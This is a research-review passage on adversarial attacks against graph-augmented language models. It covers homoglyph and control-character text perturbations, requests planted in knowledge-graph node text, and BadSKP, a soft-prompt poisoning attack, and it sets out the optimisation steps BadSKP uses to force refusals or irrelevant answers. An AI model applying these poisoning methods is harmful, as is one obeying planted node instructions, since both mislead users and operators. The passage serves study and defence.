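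Zhang, Sheng and colleagues also trained both systems on perturbed graph vectors to see whether this would protect them. On Cora under Nettack, this training raised GraphPrompter's accuracy from 61% to between 63% and 66%, depending on the method, but lowered LLaGA's from 50% to 48% with one method and to 37% with the other.

### Changing text as well as links

Both groups did considerable damage by changing node text instead of links. Olatunji and colleagues made changes a reader would hardly notice, either swapping characters for look-alikes from other alphabets or inserting hidden control characters that made the stored order of the letters differ from the displayed order. On PubMed, altering the stored order at inference time lowered LLaGA's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.28 and GraphPrompter's from 0.90 to 0.42. Changing links had lowered them to 0.73 and 0.77.

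Altering text as well as links lowered accuracy on PubMed further, to 0.12 for LLaGA and 0.19 for GraphPrompter. Guessing among three equally common labels would score about 0.33, so the models must have been producing systematically wrong labels or text that was not a valid label. Olatunji and colleagues also propose a defence, GALGUARD, that repairs both text and links.

In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) studied the reverse arrangement, in which a language model encodes each node's text and a GNN makes the final decision. They combined eight ways of encoding the text with three types of GNN, retrained all 24 combinations on poisoned graphs, and compared them with GNNs that use older, simpler text vectors, such as word counts.

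The language-model vectors usually helped. Under Nettack, with up to five altered links per target, a standard graph convolutional network (GCN) with simple vectors correctly classified 58% of its targets on Cora, and the best language-model encoder raised this to 68%. The researchers were concerned that language models might have seen Cora's papers and their topics in training, which could inflate such results, so they added a graph containing only papers from 2023 or later. The advantage there was similar, with 67% classified correctly compared with 56%. The same concern applies to the experiments with LLaGA and GraphPrompter on Cora and PubMed, but neither group ran a comparable check.

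There were exceptions. With 20% of PubMed's links altered by Metattack, a GCN scored 73% with vectors from Llama 2 and 74% with the simple vectors. The type of GNN also mattered a good deal. With the simple vectors on Cora, the GCN lost 32% of its accuracy under Nettack, while GraphSAGE, a GNN that samples a node's neighbours, lost 20%. Calling GNN encoders sturdy or fragile in general may therefore be misleading.

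Ma and colleagues report that language-model vectors also help against poisoned text. This is compatible with the large losses that the other two groups measured, because Ma and colleagues compare good text encoders with poor ones after retraining, whereas the largest losses for LLaGA and GraphPrompter came from text that changed after training. G-Retriever's GNN also starts from language-model vectors, so it may share some of the resistance to altered links. However, an attacker who edits a node's description would change those vectors directly.

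## Why instructions hidden in node text can fail

Altered node text badly damaged the systems that classify papers, but an instruction planted in node text sometimes has no effect on question answering. Lyu and colleagues planted one in a single entity's description. Three text-only systems stopped answering questions about that entity, while two systems with a graph soft prompt still answered correctly. The researchers attribute the difference to the information in the soft prompt. Their controlled experiment supports part of that explanation, but some results from their larger tests are hard to reconcile with it.

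### A request planted in one node

The test used ten questions about one entity, Cornell University. The researchers appended a request for someone's private details to the university's node text. A safety-trained model normally declines such a request, so if it responds to the request instead of the user's question, the user gets a refusal. The attacker doesn't need to know the right answer or invent a false one.

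All five systems ran on LLaMA 2-7B. Think-on-Graph, Reasoning on Graphs and StructGPT receive the graph only as text, and all three refused to answer when asked about Cornell's newspapers. G-Retriever and GNP both named The Cornellian and The Daily Sun. Lyu and colleagues report the same difference between the two groups across the ten questions.

Ten questions are too few to establish a low refusal rate. A system that refuses a quarter of such questions would still refuse none of the ten about 6% of the time. The five systems also differ in how they retrieve facts and write them out, so the soft prompt is not the only difference between the two groups. The comparison is particularly awkward for GNP because its published version doesn't pass any node text to the model.

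### Changing the text and the soft prompt separately

A second experiment avoids most of these problems by staying within G-Retriever. Lyu and colleagues combined two versions of the text, clean or with the planted request, with four soft prompts: a random vector, a vector of zeros, the vector computed from the clean subgraph, and the vector computed from the altered subgraph. They also tried both texts with no soft prompt. For the newspaper question, the answers were:

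| Soft prompt | Clean text | Text with the planted request |
|---|---|---|
| None | No newspapers | Refusal |
| Random | No newspapers | Refusal |
| Zeros | No newspapers | Refusal |
| From the clean subgraph | Correct | Correct |
| From the altered subgraph | Not reported | Correct |

The refusals show that the planted request reached the model and could determine its answer. This was worth checking because He and colleagues limited G-Retriever's text to 512 tokens, and a request past that limit would have had no effect.

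The random and zero vectors did not protect the model, so not just any extra vector in front of the text is enough. The model also doesn't need an untouched second copy of the graph to fall back on, because it still answered correctly when the vector came from the same altered subgraph as the text. One changed node among about 18 probably has little influence on the average.

Testing the altered vector with clean text, a combination that was not reported, would show whether the vector alone can spoil an answer. It probably can't, since the same vector worked alongside altered text.

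A bigger problem is that without a useful soft prompt, the model got the newspaper question wrong even in the clean-text column, where there was no attack. The soft prompt therefore affected whether the model could answer at all, and a model that can't find an answer may be easier to distract. The researchers could have separated the two effects by adding the planted request to questions that the model answers correctly from clean text alone.

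Earlier results from He and colleagues suggest that this confusion is common. On WebQSP, LLaMA 2-7B with no training scored 61% when given only the question and 41% when also given the graph as text, so the graph text evidently distracted the model even without an attack. A trained soft prompt might help the model handle such text in general, in which case resistance to planted requests would be a side effect.

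### Semantic anchoring

Lyu and colleagues hypothesize that planted instructions can fail because an informative graph soft prompt keeps the model's internal state close to the question and away from those instructions. They call this semantic anchoring.

The internal state here is the vector $\mathbf{h}$ that the model's last layer computes at the final position, just before the model generates a word. The model uses this vector to calculate the probability of each possible next token. The researchers compare it with the last layer's vectors for the tokens of the question, $\mathcal{Q}$, and for the tokens of the planted instruction, $\mathcal{C}$. The anchoring margin is the difference between the two similarities:

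$$\Delta(\mathbf{h}) = S_{\mathcal{Q}}(\mathbf{h}) - S_{\mathcal{C}}(\mathbf{h})$$

$S_{\mathcal{Q}}$ is the average of the $k$ highest cosine similarities between $\mathbf{h}$ and the question's vectors, and $S_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the same average for the planted instruction.

In an invented example with a soft prompt, $k$ is 5 and the five highest similarities to the question are 0.70, 0.65, 0.62, 0.58 and 0.55, which average 0.62. The average for the planted instruction is 0.48, so the margin is 0.62 − 0.48 = 0.14 and the state is closer to the question. Without the soft prompt, the averages are 0.41 and 0.55, so the margin is 0.41 − 0.55 = −0.14 and the state is closer to the instruction. If the hypothesis is correct, an informative soft prompt will produce a larger margin than a random or zero vector, and the planted instruction will then have less influence on the answer.

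#### What the researchers measured

Lyu and colleagues tested one part of this prediction. For each of the ten questions, they used text with the planted request and took the five highest similarities to the question's tokens, with and without the soft prompt. The similarities were higher with the soft prompt (*t*-test, $p = 0.004$). If the soft prompt made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about four times in a thousand.

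This test covers $S_{\mathcal{Q}}$ but not $S_{\mathcal{C}}$, so it does not establish that the margin grew. In the invented example, $S_{\mathcal{Q}}$ rises from 0.41 to 0.62. If $S_{\mathcal{C}}$ rose by the same amount, from 0.55 to 0.76, the margin would stay at −0.14. Token-by-token plots suggest that this did not happen. With either graph-derived vector, the high similarities fell mainly on the question, while with a random or near-zero vector they shifted towards the planted request. These plots are the only evidence about the full margin, which the researchers did not report testing statistically. All ten questions also concern Cornell, so the *p*-value does not show whether the effect would appear with other entities.

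A clear increase in the margin could be a result of the model answering the question rather than the reason it answers. The model uses $\mathbf{h}$ to choose its next word, so when it is about to name a newspaper, $\mathbf{h}$ will probably resemble the vectors of a question about newspapers, whatever led the model to that answer. A more direct test of the cause would remove the soft prompt, move $\mathbf{h}$ towards the question's vectors, and count how many refusals remain.

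### Could training explain the resistance?

Unlike a random vector, G-Retriever's soft prompt carries information about Cornell and also reflects the training of the GNN and projector that produce it. They were trained on graph questions whose known answers are mostly short names and presumably never refusals. The soft prompt may therefore push the model towards a short answer, regardless of what the graph contains about the entity.

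Tian and colleagues designed GNP's soft prompt to supply a task instruction as well as knowledge from the graph. They also added a second trained prompt that was the same for every question in a dataset, but it brought no improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy. This suggests that the graph-derived prompt already provided the general guidance the model needed.

The experiment with random and zero vectors can't separate these two roles, because such vectors provide neither information about the graph nor the effects of training. Two controls that Lyu and colleagues don't report would help. The first would use a setup from He and colleagues, who measured how much the graph encoder contributed to accuracy by replacing it with ten trained vectors that were the same for every question. If a system with those vectors refused when its text contained the planted request, that would support semantic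 anchoring. If it still answered, training would be the better explanation. The second control would use a soft prompt from the wrong subgraph, such as Switzerland's for a question about Cornell.

Trained vectors can protect a model without any information about the question. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five vectors to place before the input to open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The vectors contain no graph data and stay the same for every input. On the largest benchmark, with more than 31,000 samples, handwritten injections succeeded 0.24% of the time on average across four models, compared with more than 11% under three other defences that leave the model's weights unchanged.

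However, Chen and colleagues trained their vectors to make the model ignore injections, which appeared in half of the training examples. G-Retriever's module had no such training. The result therefore shows that resistance doesn't require information specific to the question, but it doesn't show whether ordinary training on graph questions is enough.

There is also weak evidence against the training explanation. Reasoning on Graphs trains the language model itself to plan paths, yet the model still refused to answer the newspaper question. This evidence is weak because planning a path is a different task from answering with a soft prompt present.

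### Larger tests of text-only attacks

Lyu and colleagues also compared BadSKP, their attack that tunes planted text to change the soft prompt, with two text-only attacks. Attack Command Prompt Injection (ACPI) adds a fixed, handwritten instruction to each poisoned node. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a string of tokens, using the model's gradients to decide which tokens to replace. The tests covered Cornell University and Joe Biden from WebQSP, and Switzerland and Chicago from CWQ, with 300 questions and answers for each. The attacker could add up to 15 nodes.

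In the main test, both attacks nearly always failed to force a refusal. ACPI's attack success rate was 0 for all four entities on both G-Retriever and GNP, and GCG's was between 0 and 0.13. Because the test used 300 questions per entity, these results are much stronger evidence of resistance than those from the original ten questions.

Changing the GNN inside G-Retriever made a large difference, though. The table shows the rate of forced refusals for four encoders, along with the system's accuracy on untargeted questions during the ACPI test.

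| GNN encoder | Accuracy | ACPI refusals | GCG refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Graph attention network | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| CGCNN, designed for crystals | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Graph Transformer | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0 |

The main test probably used the graph attention network as its encoder, because the figures for that network match the main test's figures for Chicago. That network was the only one of the four encoders with no forced refusals. With the Graph Transformer, which He and colleagues used, a fixed sentence in the node text forced a refusal 44% of the time.

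These results do not fit semantic anchoring well. If a more informative soft prompt gives more protection, more accurate systems should refuse less often. But the graph attention network, CGCNN and the Graph Transformer were almost equally accurate, and their refusal rates ranged from 0 to 0.62. Accuracy is only a rough measure of how much information a soft prompt contains, but it is the best one available here.

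#### Planted text also changes the soft prompt

One way to defend the hypothesis is to point out that ACPI and GCG are not strictly text-only. Any change to node text reaches the soft prompt through the text encoder, although Lyu and colleagues describe both as attacks that do not manipulate the soft prompt. If an attacker adds 15 nodes to a WebQSP subgraph of average size, the planted nodes are 15 of the 33 nodes and make up 45% of the pooled average. That could change the soft prompt considerably, even if the attacker did not try to steer it.

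Some encoders may pass on more of this change than others. If so, the refusals with CGCNN and the Graph Transformer might occur because the attack damaged the protective vector. One could check this as in the earlier experiment, by combining the altered text with a soft prompt from the clean subgraph for each encoder. If the refusals stopped, the damaged vector would be the cause, which would be consistent with anchoring. If they continued, a clean, informative soft prompt would not be enough to protect the model.

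#### Other language models

The results also depended on the language model. GCG forced refusals at a rate of 0.55 on LLaMA3-8B, but 0 on LLaMA 2-7B, Qwen3-8B and an 8B Mistral model. ACPI scored 0 on all four. These are all small models, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

Strangely, GCG never forced a refusal with CGCNN, even though it optimises its text, while ACPI's handwritten sentence did so 62% of the time. GCG's search may have failed to find useful text. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, GCG was far more effective than a handwritten injection. It succeeded 95.2% of the time on average against undefended models, and 48.8% of the time against models with the five protective vectors. GCG's zeros on G-Retriever may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

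Some evidence from other systems suggests that attacks on one channel tend to do poorly. *Trojaning the Alignment* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports low success rates for text-only and graph-only backdoors against models that classify nodes. In the main test on G-Retriever and GNP, BadSKP forced refusals far more often than either baseline.

### Misleading answers and ordinary mistakes

The text-only attacks scored much higher when the goal was a misleading or irrelevant answer. For this goal, ACPI plants a sentence telling the model not to give the correct answer. In the main test, the ASR ranged from 0.33 to 0.88. The table compares these rates with the share of ordinary questions each system got wrong before any attack.

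| System and entity | Ordinary errors | ACPI | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Retriever, Switzerland | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| G-Retriever, Chicago | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| G-Retriever, Joe Biden | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| G-Retriever, Cornell University | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| GNP, Switzerland | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| GNP, Chicago | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| GNP, Joe Biden | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| GNP, Cornell University | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

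It is unclear what counts as a success here, because the scoring rule requires a target string and an irrelevant answer has no fixed wording. Lyu and colleagues describe this goal as moving the response away from the question's meaning rather than towards a particular string. They may have counted any answer that lacked the correct one, in which case ordinary mistakes would count as successful attacks. This is an inference, because they don't report how often the same questions get irrelevant answers without an attack.

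A rough correction shows how much this could matter. Suppose the system would get a share $e$ of the questions wrong anyway, and the attack spoils a share $a$ of the rest. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = e + (1 - e)\,a$$

For ACPI against G-Retriever on Chicago, $e = 0.27$ and the ASR is 0.33, so $a = 0.06 / 0.73$, or about 0.08. Most of the apparent successes could be ordinary mistakes. For ACPI against GNP on Cornell, the same calculation gives 0.42 / 0.55, or about 0.76, so the attack would still have spoiled most of the otherwise correct answers.

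The correction assumes that questions about the target are as hard as the others, which may be false. In tests of the baselines on G-Retriever with a tampered soft-prompt module, GCG scored 0.28 for misleading answers about Cornell, although the system got 47% of ordinary questions wrong. Either the Cornell questions were easier or the scoring did not count every mistake.

If the high rates are mostly real, a soft prompt often fails to keep the model on the question, contrary to what semantic anchoring would predict. Few refusals and many wrong answers would fit the training explanation better, since a system that has learned always to give a short answer would seldom refuse but could still be wrong. One could check this by having a user ask G-Retriever directly for someone's private details. If it no longer refused, the soft prompt would be suppressing refusals in general, and the near-zero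 rates in the main test would be weak evidence of resistance to planted instructions.

Lyu and colleagues have therefore shown resistance only to forced refusals, and that resistance depends on the encoder and the language model. Their results give no good reason to expect a soft prompt to stop planted text from making an answer wrong.

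## Steering the soft prompt through poisoned nodes

An attacker who can write node text can use it to steer the soft prompt, even if the language model doesn't obey the text itself. The text passes through the text encoder and the GNN into the soft prompt, so the attacker can choose words for the vector they produce. Lyu and colleagues designed BadSKP to use this route. In their main test, it made G-Retriever refuse between 93% and 100% of questions about a chosen entity, while a plain planted instruction caused no refusals. These results come from the frozen setting, in which the attacker alters only the graph. It is less certain that the soft prompt causes the refusals.

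### Working backwards from a refusal

The attacker picks a trigger entity, such as Cornell University, adds words to its description, and links new nodes to it (up to 15 in the main tests). Each new node contains a copy of the entity's description plus added words of its own. The added words consist of a plain instruction and further wording that BadSKP tunes.

Tuning the wording of poisoned nodes is hard because the text affects the answer through a long chain of text encoder, GNN, pooling, projector and language model. Lyu and colleagues argue that token-by-token searches such as GCG do badly because pooling dilutes each node's influence. Changing one word in one of twenty nodes barely moves the soft prompt, so the search can't easily tell which changes help. BadSKP avoids this problem by starting at the end of the chain, with the state the attacker wants the language model to be in.

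#### A target in the hidden space

The target is a vector $\mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ in the space of the model's last layer, at the position that determines the next token. To force refusals, the attacker collects a set $\Pi$ of prompts that the model reliably refuses and averages the states they produce:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{adv}} = \frac{1}{|\Pi|} \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} f_{\mathrm{LLM}}(\pi)$$

Here $f_{\mathrm{LLM}}(\pi)$ is the last-layer state for prompt $\pi$. A model can word a refusal in many ways, so the attacker uses the average as a single point in the region these refusals share. The later stages need this point to measure progress.

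For irrelevant answers, the target is $\mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{adv}} = -\mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{cln}}$, the exact opposite of the state that the model reaches with the untouched graph. In both cases the attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}} = -\cos(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{adv}})$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the state the altered graph produces. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the two vectors point the same way.

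BadSKP steers the soft prompt in the direction opposite a correct state, which doesn't correspond to any particular wrong answer. The attack can therefore spoil an answer about Cornell's newspapers, but the attacker doesn't choose which newspaper the model names instead. An attacker could presumably build a target from states that precede a chosen false answer, but Lyu and colleagues do not test this.

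#### Node vectors that reach the target

BadSKP next treats the vector of a poisoned node, $\mathbf{s}_v$, as a list of numbers it can change freely, whether or not any text would produce them:

$$\mathbf{s}_v^* = \underset{\mathbf{s}_v}{\arg\max}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(f_{\mathrm{LLM}}([\tilde{e}(\mathbf{s}_v); E_t]),\ \mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{adv}}\big)\Big]$$

The term $\tilde{e}(\mathbf{s}_v)$ is the soft prompt that results when node $v$ has this vector, and $E_t$ holds the token vectors of the altered graph text and the question. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over example questions about the trigger entity, so that the result doesn't depend on how one user words a question.

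Numbers are easier to tune than words because they can change by tiny amounts. The attacker can propagate the error back from the language model's state through the projector and the GNN to each number in the node's vector. To do this, the attacker needs the weights of every component along the way but doesn't change them.

#### Text that produces those vectors

Someone who can edit only the graph has no way to insert a vector into it, so BadSKP has to find text whose encoding lies close to the optimised vector. If $A_v$ is the node's text with the planted instruction, and $\tau$ is the extra wording, the objective is

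$$\tau^* = \underset{\tau}{\arg\max}\ \cos\big(f_{\mathrm{enc}}(A_v \oplus \tau),\ \mathbf{s}_v^*\big)$$

where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text and $f_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the text encoder. A small language model restricts the search to words that are plausible in context, which should make the result fairly fluent. An attacker who could overwrite stored node vectors would not need this stage at all.

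Some of the effect is probably lost when the optimised vectors are converted to text. Only some vectors correspond to any text, and fewer still to fluent text. Cosine similarity also ignores magnitude, so a text vector can point in the right direction and still affect the GNN differently from the optimised one. Lyu and colleagues do not report how close the final text comes to its target vectors. They varied the length of the tuned wording from 10 to 50 tokens in attacks on G-Retriever with Cornell as the trigger. The ASR rose substantially up to 30 tokens and little after that, which is consistent with short additions leaving too little room for a good match.

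BadSKP tunes Cornell's own text first and then adds the new nodes one at a time, running the search again for each. This avoids a very large search over all the nodes at once, and it may also let a later node make up for a poor match in an earlier one.

### Why one poisoned node is rarely enough

G-Retriever averages the node vectors after the GNN has processed them. If $n$ clean nodes have the average vector $\bar{h}_{\mathrm{cln}}$ and $m$ poisoned nodes have the average vector $\bar{h}_{\mathrm{poi}}$, the pooled vector is

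$$\bar{h} = \frac{n}{n+m}\,\bar{h}_{\mathrm{cln}} + \frac{m}{n+m}\,\bar{h}_{\mathrm{poi}}$$

One poisoned node among 20 clean ones has 1/21 of the weight in the pooled vector, or 4.8%. Fifteen poisoned nodes have 15/35, or 43%. To move the pooled vector by one unit, the single node's vector would have to lie 21 units from the clean average, while fifteen nodes would each need to lie only about 2.3 units away. The attacker has to produce these vectors from plausible text, which may never yield one 21 units away.

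Message passing complicates the calculation because the GNN mixes neighbouring nodes before the system averages them. Suppose the 20 original nodes are Cornell and 19 others that link only to it, and the attacker attaches 15 more to Cornell. In a simplified GNN, each node's new vector is the plain average of its own vector and its neighbours'. After one round, the planted nodes' starting vectors make up only about 23% of the pooled vector, because half of each planted node's new vector comes from Cornell. Cornell's own starting vector makes up about 49%.

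Since BadSKP also changes Cornell's text, altered text would account for more than 70% in this example. Changing Cornell's text alone, without adding any nodes, would still give about 48%. A central entity can therefore have much more influence than its single place in the average suggests. A real GNN learns how much each neighbour counts, and it may pass information along a link in only one direction, so the actual shares could be very different. GNP is harder still to analyse because Tian and colleagues put two attention steps before the averaging.

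Lyu and colleagues tested the refusal attack with 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 added nodes, and the attack success rate (ASR) rose with each increase. With 20 original nodes and simple averaging, the added nodes would have 0%, 20%, 33%, 43% and 50% of the weight. The rise in ASR is consistent with this growing weight and suggests that changing the central entity alone gave a weaker attack. However, each added node also puts another copy of the planted instruction into the prompt, so some of the rise could come from the repeated text.

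### Results with an untouched model

The four datasets mentioned in the abstract of Lyu and colleagues' paper are the same four entities used to test the text-only attacks, two each from WebQSP and CWQ, with 300 questions per entity. The researchers measured accuracy separately, on questions that did not involve the trigger. Both systems ran on LLaMA 2-7B.

| System and trigger entity | Forced refusals | Irrelevant answers | Accuracy on other questions: no attack | With refusal attack | With irrelevant-answer attack |
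|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Retriever, Switzerland | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| G-Retriever, Chicago | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| G-Retriever, Joe Biden | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| G-Retriever, Cornell University | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| GNP, Switzerland | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GNP, Chicago | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| GNP, Joe Biden | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
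| GNP, Cornell University | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The refusal figures are the clearest evidence that BadSKP works, since the text-only attacks never exceeded 0.13 in the same test.

BadSKP's advantage in producing irrelevant answers depends on the system. On G-Retriever, it beat the better of the two text-only attacks by 26 to 44 percentage points. On GNP, the gain was 11 points for Switzerland, 3 each for Biden and Cornell, and zero for Chicago, where GCG also scored 0.80. Mistakes that the systems make without an attack inflate some of these figures. With the earlier correction, the rate of 0.88 for G-Retriever on Chicago means that the attack spoiled about 84% of the answers that would otherwise have been correct, compared with 67% for GNP.

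Accuracy on other questions fell by at most five percentage points, which Lyu and colleagues count as evidence of stealth. In the frozen setting, accuracy on them is almost guaranteed to change little, because the model is unchanged and receives the same input as before for any question whose subgraph contains no altered nodes. The small drops may come from questions whose subgraphs include the trigger entity, or from variation between runs. Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues found in *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (2026) that evaluating the same G-Retriever weights twice on WebQSP changed the score by one percentage point.

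Lyu and colleagues also don't explain where the test questions came from. WebQSP has only 4,737 questions, according to He and colleagues, so 300 about Cornell University would be more than 6% of the benchmark. Lyu and colleagues may have included any question whose subgraph contains the university, or written new ones. They don't say how many example questions they used for tuning or whether these were separate from the test questions.

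#### Other encoders and language models

Changing the GNN inside G-Retriever weakened BadSKP and sometimes removed its advantage. The table compares it with ACPI's handwritten instruction.

| GNN encoder | Refusals: BadSKP | Refusals: ACPI | Irrelevant answers: BadSKP | Irrelevant answers: ACPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Graph attention network | 1.00 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
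| CGCNN | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Graph Transformer | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

With CGCNN and the Graph Transformer, the plain instruction produced more irrelevant answers than BadSKP did. GCG also beat BadSKP on the Graph Transformer, scoring 0.77. If each figure is based on 300 questions, the gap of 0.04 for CGCNN could easily be due to chance, but the gap of 0.11 for the Graph Transformer probably isn't. Lyu and colleagues nevertheless describe BadSKP as substantially stronger than the text-only attacks across all the encoders.

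This exception matters because He and colleagues used the Graph Transformer as the encoder in G-Retriever's own experiments. BadSKP's planted text contains the same kind of instruction as ACPI's, so the tuned wording seems to have made the instruction less effective here, perhaps by distracting the model from it. The attention network's figures match those for Chicago in the main test, so the whole comparison of encoders probably used only that entity.

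The results were more consistent across language models, although the researchers tested only forced refusals. The ASR was 1.00 on LLaMA 2-7B and Qwen3-8B, 0.81 on LLaMA3-8B and 0.80 on an 8B Mistral model. Since the attacker knows the exact model in advance, the results don't show whether text tuned for one system would work on another.

### Does the soft prompt carry the attack?

No independent group appears to have repeated the BadSKP experiments since the preprint came out in May 2026. BadSKP is also difficult to compare with other attacks. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports that researchers have evaluated each attack on graph-based retrieval with its own test system and definition of success.

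The most relevant later evidence comes from Di Francesco and colleagues, who studied G-Retriever with no attacker present. They found that its soft prompts for different questions were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity between 0.985 and 0.998 across three benchmarks and several encoders and language models. The pooled vectors that the GNN passed to the projector varied much more, with similarities between 0.42 and 0.69, so the similarity between soft prompts seems to arise mainly in the projector.

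The projector has the form

$$\mathbf{t} = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_1) + \mathbf{b}_2$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the pooled vector and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Even before training, a projector of this kind turned clearly different inputs into nearly identical outputs. Training on correct answers gives it little reason to change, because the graph's text already contains the facts.

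The researchers then swapped soft prompts in a trained G-Retriever running on LLaMA 2-7B. On WebQSP, using a soft prompt computed from the wrong graph lowered the score by only 0.6 percentage points, and using one from another question lowered it by 0.9. They count only differences above two points as clear effects. But replacing the soft prompt with zeros lowered scores by 60 to 82 points, depending on the benchmark. A single vector used for every question, trained through the same projector without any graph, scored 71.3% on WebQSP, compared with 70.3% for G-Retriever.

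So the model needs a trained soft prompt but makes little measurable use of what the prompt contains about a particular graph. This favours training over semantic anchoring as the reason planted requests fail, although Di Francesco and colleagues did not test planted requests. It also raises a difficulty for BadSKP, because if ordinary graphs barely change the soft prompt, fifteen nodes of plausible text might not change it much either.

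In that case, the refusals could come from the textual channel. BadSKP's tuned wording also reaches the model as text, repeated with variations across up to 16 nodes, and at up to 50 tokens per node it could add 800 tokens. If Lyu and colleagues kept G-Retriever's limit of 512 tokens for the graph's text, the planted wording might push genuine facts out of the prompt. Losing those facts would help explain wrong answers, but not refusals. It can't explain all the wrong answers, because GCG could use equally long additions and produced fewer wrong answers on G-Retriever in the main test.

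The graph channel may still matter, because Di Francesco and colleagues measured the effect of ordinary graphs, while an attacker searches for unusual vectors that have the largest possible effect. Small differences between soft prompts can sometimes change answers. With Qwen2.5-3B on a benchmark of small argument graphs, using the wrong graph's soft prompt lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, although the soft prompts had a similarity of 0.998. BadSKP's search chose wording for its effect on the soft prompt, and that wording forced refusals where both text-only attacks failed.

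To measure how much each channel contributes, one could combine BadSKP's altered text with a soft prompt from the clean graph, and its altered soft prompt with clean text. Lyu and colleagues ran nearly all such combinations for a simple planted request but report none for BadSKP. The existing results show that tuned node text can control these systems, but not that it does so mainly through the soft prompt.

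### What the attacker needs

BadSKP requires white-box access to the whole system as well as permission to edit the knowledge graph. Public language model weights are not enough, because an operator who trains a GNN and projector in-house may never publish those parts. Full access is more plausible when the operator downloads a ready-made module that anyone can inspect. Otherwise, an attacker could train a substitute system and hope that the poisoned text also works on the real one, but the experiments do not test this kind of transfer.

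The planted nodes may also be easy to spot. Fifteen new entities that all link to Cornell University and start with a copy of its description would look strange to a human curator, even though the text added to each one is fluent. Software that searches a graph for duplicate entities might also flag them.

#### Would retrieval select the poisoned nodes?

Lyu and colleagues add their nodes to subgraphs that the system has already retrieved, so they measure the attack success rate (ASR) only when every planted node reaches the model. In a real attack, the nodes would be in the full graph, and the system might retrieve other nodes instead. The paper does not test this.

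G-Retriever would probably not select all fifteen planted nodes. Its selection rule gives prizes to only three nodes and five links on WebQSP, so at most eight planted nodes, each attached to Cornell by a single link, could be worth including.

The planted nodes' weight would depend on their number and on how many of the eight prizes they and their links received, which could vary by question. The planted nodes copy the description of the entity in the question, so they may well rank among the most relevant nodes. If they and their links received all eight prizes, the system would have no reason to include genuine nodes, and the altered text would dominate a very small subgraph. If they received only one or two, the attack would be close to the weak case of a single node among twenty.

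An attacker could get planted nodes into the retrieved subgraph more easily with GNP as Tian and colleagues published it, because its two-link retrieval would automatically include any node attached directly to Cornell. But it would also include all of Cornell's genuine neighbours, which would reduce the planted nodes' share of the subgraph.

Results for graphs that software builds from documents also suggest that retrieval should be tested separately. *GraphRAG-LTM* (2026) measured how well such a system found the facts needed for an answer, using a score that balances missing facts against irrelevant ones. With LLaMA3-8B, the average score was 36.6% without an attack, 35.5% under a prompt-injection attack and 30.9% under an attack designed with the graph in mind. These systems don't use soft prompts, and the score doesn't count how many planted nodes the retriever selects. But the results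 do show that an attack can harm retrieval much more when its design takes the graph into account.

### A backdoor with no altered model

Lyu and colleagues call BadSKP a backdoor in both the trojaned and frozen settings. The term fits its usual meaning in the trojaned setting, where the attacker also supplies the soft-prompt module, because the hidden behaviour is in the model's weights. But in the frozen setting, the model is unchanged.

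The attack can still arguably be called a backdoor, because the system refuses questions about Cornell and answers the rest normally, and a user couldn't tell this from behaviour that had been trained into it. Lyu and colleagues follow earlier work on retrieval systems, which also uses "backdoor" for poisoned documents that affect only certain questions.

But this usage is very broad. If someone replaced the newspapers in Cornell's entry with false ones, the system would also give wrong answers about Cornell and correct answers elsewhere, yet few people would call that a backdoor. "Entity-targeted poisoning" describes the frozen attack more precisely.

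The name affects where an operator would look for the fault. An operator can remove a backdoor in a module by inspecting or replacing its weights, but in the frozen setting the module is clean and the operator has to restore the graph. Retraining the GNN and projector might weaken the attack, since the attack's wording depends on their exact weights, but the planted instructions would remain in the text.

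The trigger also differs: a backdoor in the weights can respond to the name "Cornell University" in a question, while the frozen attack depends on which nodes the system retrieves. A question about universities in Ithaca could trigger the attack without naming Cornell if the system retrieved the altered nodes, and a question that names Cornell would be safe if the system didn't retrieve them.

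## Backdoors in supplied soft prompts, projectors and encoders

An attacker can also build the hidden behaviour into a module and wait for someone to download it. Training a GNN and a projector takes data and computing time, so an operator may prefer a ready-made pair from a public repository. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (Xue, Lai and colleagues, 2025) cites PoisonGPT, an altered language model that behaved normally except on certain historical questions and stayed on Hugging Face for days. Researchers have since built backdoors into several kinds of graph module. Most of these attacks make a model misclassify a node, and only BadSKP targets question answering.

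### Why reading a soft prompt doesn't help

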